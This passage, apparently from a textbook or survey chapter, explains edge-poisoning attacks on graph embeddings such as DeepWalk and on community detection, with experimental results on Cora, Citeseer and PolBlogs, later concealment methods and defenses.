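In the graph of two triangles, the second-largest eigenvalue is 0.795. Its eigenvector is 0.315 for A and B, 0.186 for C, −0.186 for D, and −0.315 for E and F, so the sign of each entry shows which triangle the node belongs to. An eigenvalue close to 1 means that random walks tend to stay in the triangle where they start. Adding an edge from C to E changes the eigenvalue by an estimated 2 × 0.186 × (−0.315) − 0.795 × (0.186² + 0.315²), or about −0.22, which would lower it to 0.57. The true value is 0.66. The error is large because one edge is a big change to a graph with only seven edges, but Bojchevski and Günnemann found the errors negligible on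 real networks.

The attack then works as follows:

1. Collect the candidate changes. For removals these are all edges except one per node, so that no node loses its last connection. For additions they are 20,000 random pairs of unconnected nodes.
2. For each candidate, estimate the new eigenvalues and use them to calculate an upper bound on each singular value of *M*.
3. Add up the squared bounds beyond the first *K* to estimate the embedding's error.
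4. Make the changes with the largest estimated error, up to the budget.

The estimate leaves out the logarithm because no tool was available for tracking how it affects the singular values. Across 20,000 possible changes to Cora, the estimate still had a correlation of 0.90 with the true error, compared with 0.11 for a simpler method based on gradients. Estimating the eigenvalue changes took a few seconds.

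### What the changed edges did

Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained DeepWalk on each poisoned graph and used the new embeddings to classify the nodes. They tested the citation networks Cora and Citeseer (2,110 papers) and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. On PolBlogs, adding 6 percent more edges reduced classification performance by more than 23 percent, while removing edges reduced it less. On Cora, the attack did at most about 5 percent more damage than the strongest simple alternative, such as removing the edges of the most connected nodes. The attack still worked when half of the nodes were off-limits, though it did less damage.

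They chose the edges to remove using DeepWalk's matrix, then trained other models on the same poisoned graph. The table gives the change in F1 score, in percent, after 500 edges are removed. These are 6.3 percent of the edges in Cora and 13.6 percent in Citeseer. The number after each slash is the result of removing the 500 most central edges instead.

| Model trained on the poisoned graph | Cora | Citeseer |
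|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, computed from the matrix | −5.2 / −0.7 | −9.7 / −2.2 |
| DeepWalk, trained on walks | −4.7 / −1.2 | −11.5 / −2.3 |
| node2vec | −3.5 / −0.6 | −10.2 / −1.0 |
| Spectral embedding | −4.6 / −0.5 | −4.6 / +0.4 |
| Label propagation | −9.0 / −2.7 | −6.3 / −3.2 |
| Graph convolutional network | −2.3 / −0.6 | −8.6 / −1.4 |

The last two models also learn from the labels of some nodes, and the attack harmed them too, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model the defender uses. The evidence is weakest for the graph convolutional network, a neural network that combines each node's data with its neighbors'. When 250 edges were removed from Cora, the attack lowered this network's performance by 3.3 percent, while the simple alternative lowered it by 6.3 percent.

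A loss of 5 percent on Cora required removing hundreds of citations, so the results also do not show that a few edges ruin an embedding. An attacker cannot easily delete citations from other people's papers. The PolBlogs result is more worrying for social networks and the web, where adding edges is easy.

In a second attack, Bojchevski and Günnemann tried to get a single chosen node misclassified by changing only its own edges. They succeeded for about 78 percent of the nodes in Cora, compared with 34 percent for random changes. The budget was generous, however, allowing three more changes than the node had edges. A paper with three citations could have all of them replaced with three others. Nodes with many edges were harder to misclassify.

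### Hiding a few nodes or ruining the whole result

The attack on the whole embedding is an availability attack, since it makes the lists worse for every later use. The attack on one node is an integrity attack, as are DICE and the botnet attacks, which hide particular nodes and don't need to disturb the rest. The defender can sometimes notice an availability attack because the results get worse everywhere, whereas moving one node out of its community changes almost nothing else.

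Most later work on attacking community detection is about hiding groups or individuals. *Hide and Seek* (2021) hides a chosen community by changing a limited number of edges, without knowledge of the whole network. *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* (2023) hides one person's membership, and treats hiding a whole group as a separate task for each member. But hiding one member can make others easier to find. In the example of the two triangles, C escaped by joining the other group, which made A and B easier to identify as a pair.

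*Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for needing a fixed budget in advance and proposes changes that leave every node's degree unchanged. Suppose A and B drop their edge, E and F drop theirs, and A connects to E and B to F. All six nodes have as many edges as before, but the original split now scores only 0.071, while one that puts A with E and the other four nodes together scores 0.122. A defender who looks for sudden changes in how many friends people have would not detect this. But the attacker needs help from outsiders, because E and F must drop old friends to accept new ones without gaining edges.

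Attacks on embeddings also differ in their goals. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) changes edges to mislead predictions about which nodes are connected, made with DeepWalk and LINE, a similar method. Bojchevski and Günnemann also tested such an attack, which reduced the quality of these predictions on Cora by almost 10 percent but required changing about 12.5 percent of the edges. *Adversarial Attack on Network Embeddings via Supervised Network Poisoning* (2021) uses node labels to choose the changes, so it helps only an attacker who has labels, even though the learner has none.

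### Defenses and self-supervised graph learning

Defenders may struggle to recognize adversarial edges and delete them before learning. Bojchevski and Günnemann examined the 1,000 edges in Cora that their attack ranked highest. These edges connected nodes of low, medium and high degree and were about as central as the others, so a defender could not have identified them by node degree or edge centrality. A filter designed for this attack might do better.

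Many newer graph models use self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the data rather than from labels. Graph contrastive learning works like the contrastive clustering of images described earlier, except that the program alters its two copies of the graph by, for instance, dropping random edges. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) identifies a spectral weakness, which concerns the strength of the patterns in the learned numbers, in recommendation systems that use this method, even though dropping edges in training might be expected to make a model less sensitive to a few false ones. The paper also proposes a defense.

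Contrastive learning can also help a defender. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) uses it to find nodes whose labels do not fit their neighborhoods. The method then gives some of these nodes the most harmful wrong labels and trains the model to withstand them. Because it defends against false labels, it does not directly protect an unsupervised learner against false edges.

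*SA²GFM* (2025) deals with poisoned graphs directly. It pretrains a general graph model with a technique meant to keep informative patterns and discard the rest, then adapts the model to a particular task. Under the strongest targeted poisoning in its tests on Wiki-CS, a network of Wikipedia articles about computer science, it classified only 50.7 percent of nodes correctly, slightly more than the best rival's 46.4 percent.

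*Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) uses game theory to analyze attack and defense together, and *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies how to hide groups from graph neural networks. Chen and colleagues assumed that the defender chooses the settings first and the attacker responds. A defender who reruns their test whenever the botnet changes would keep the burden on the attacker high, but would have to keep more patterns and check more clusters each time.
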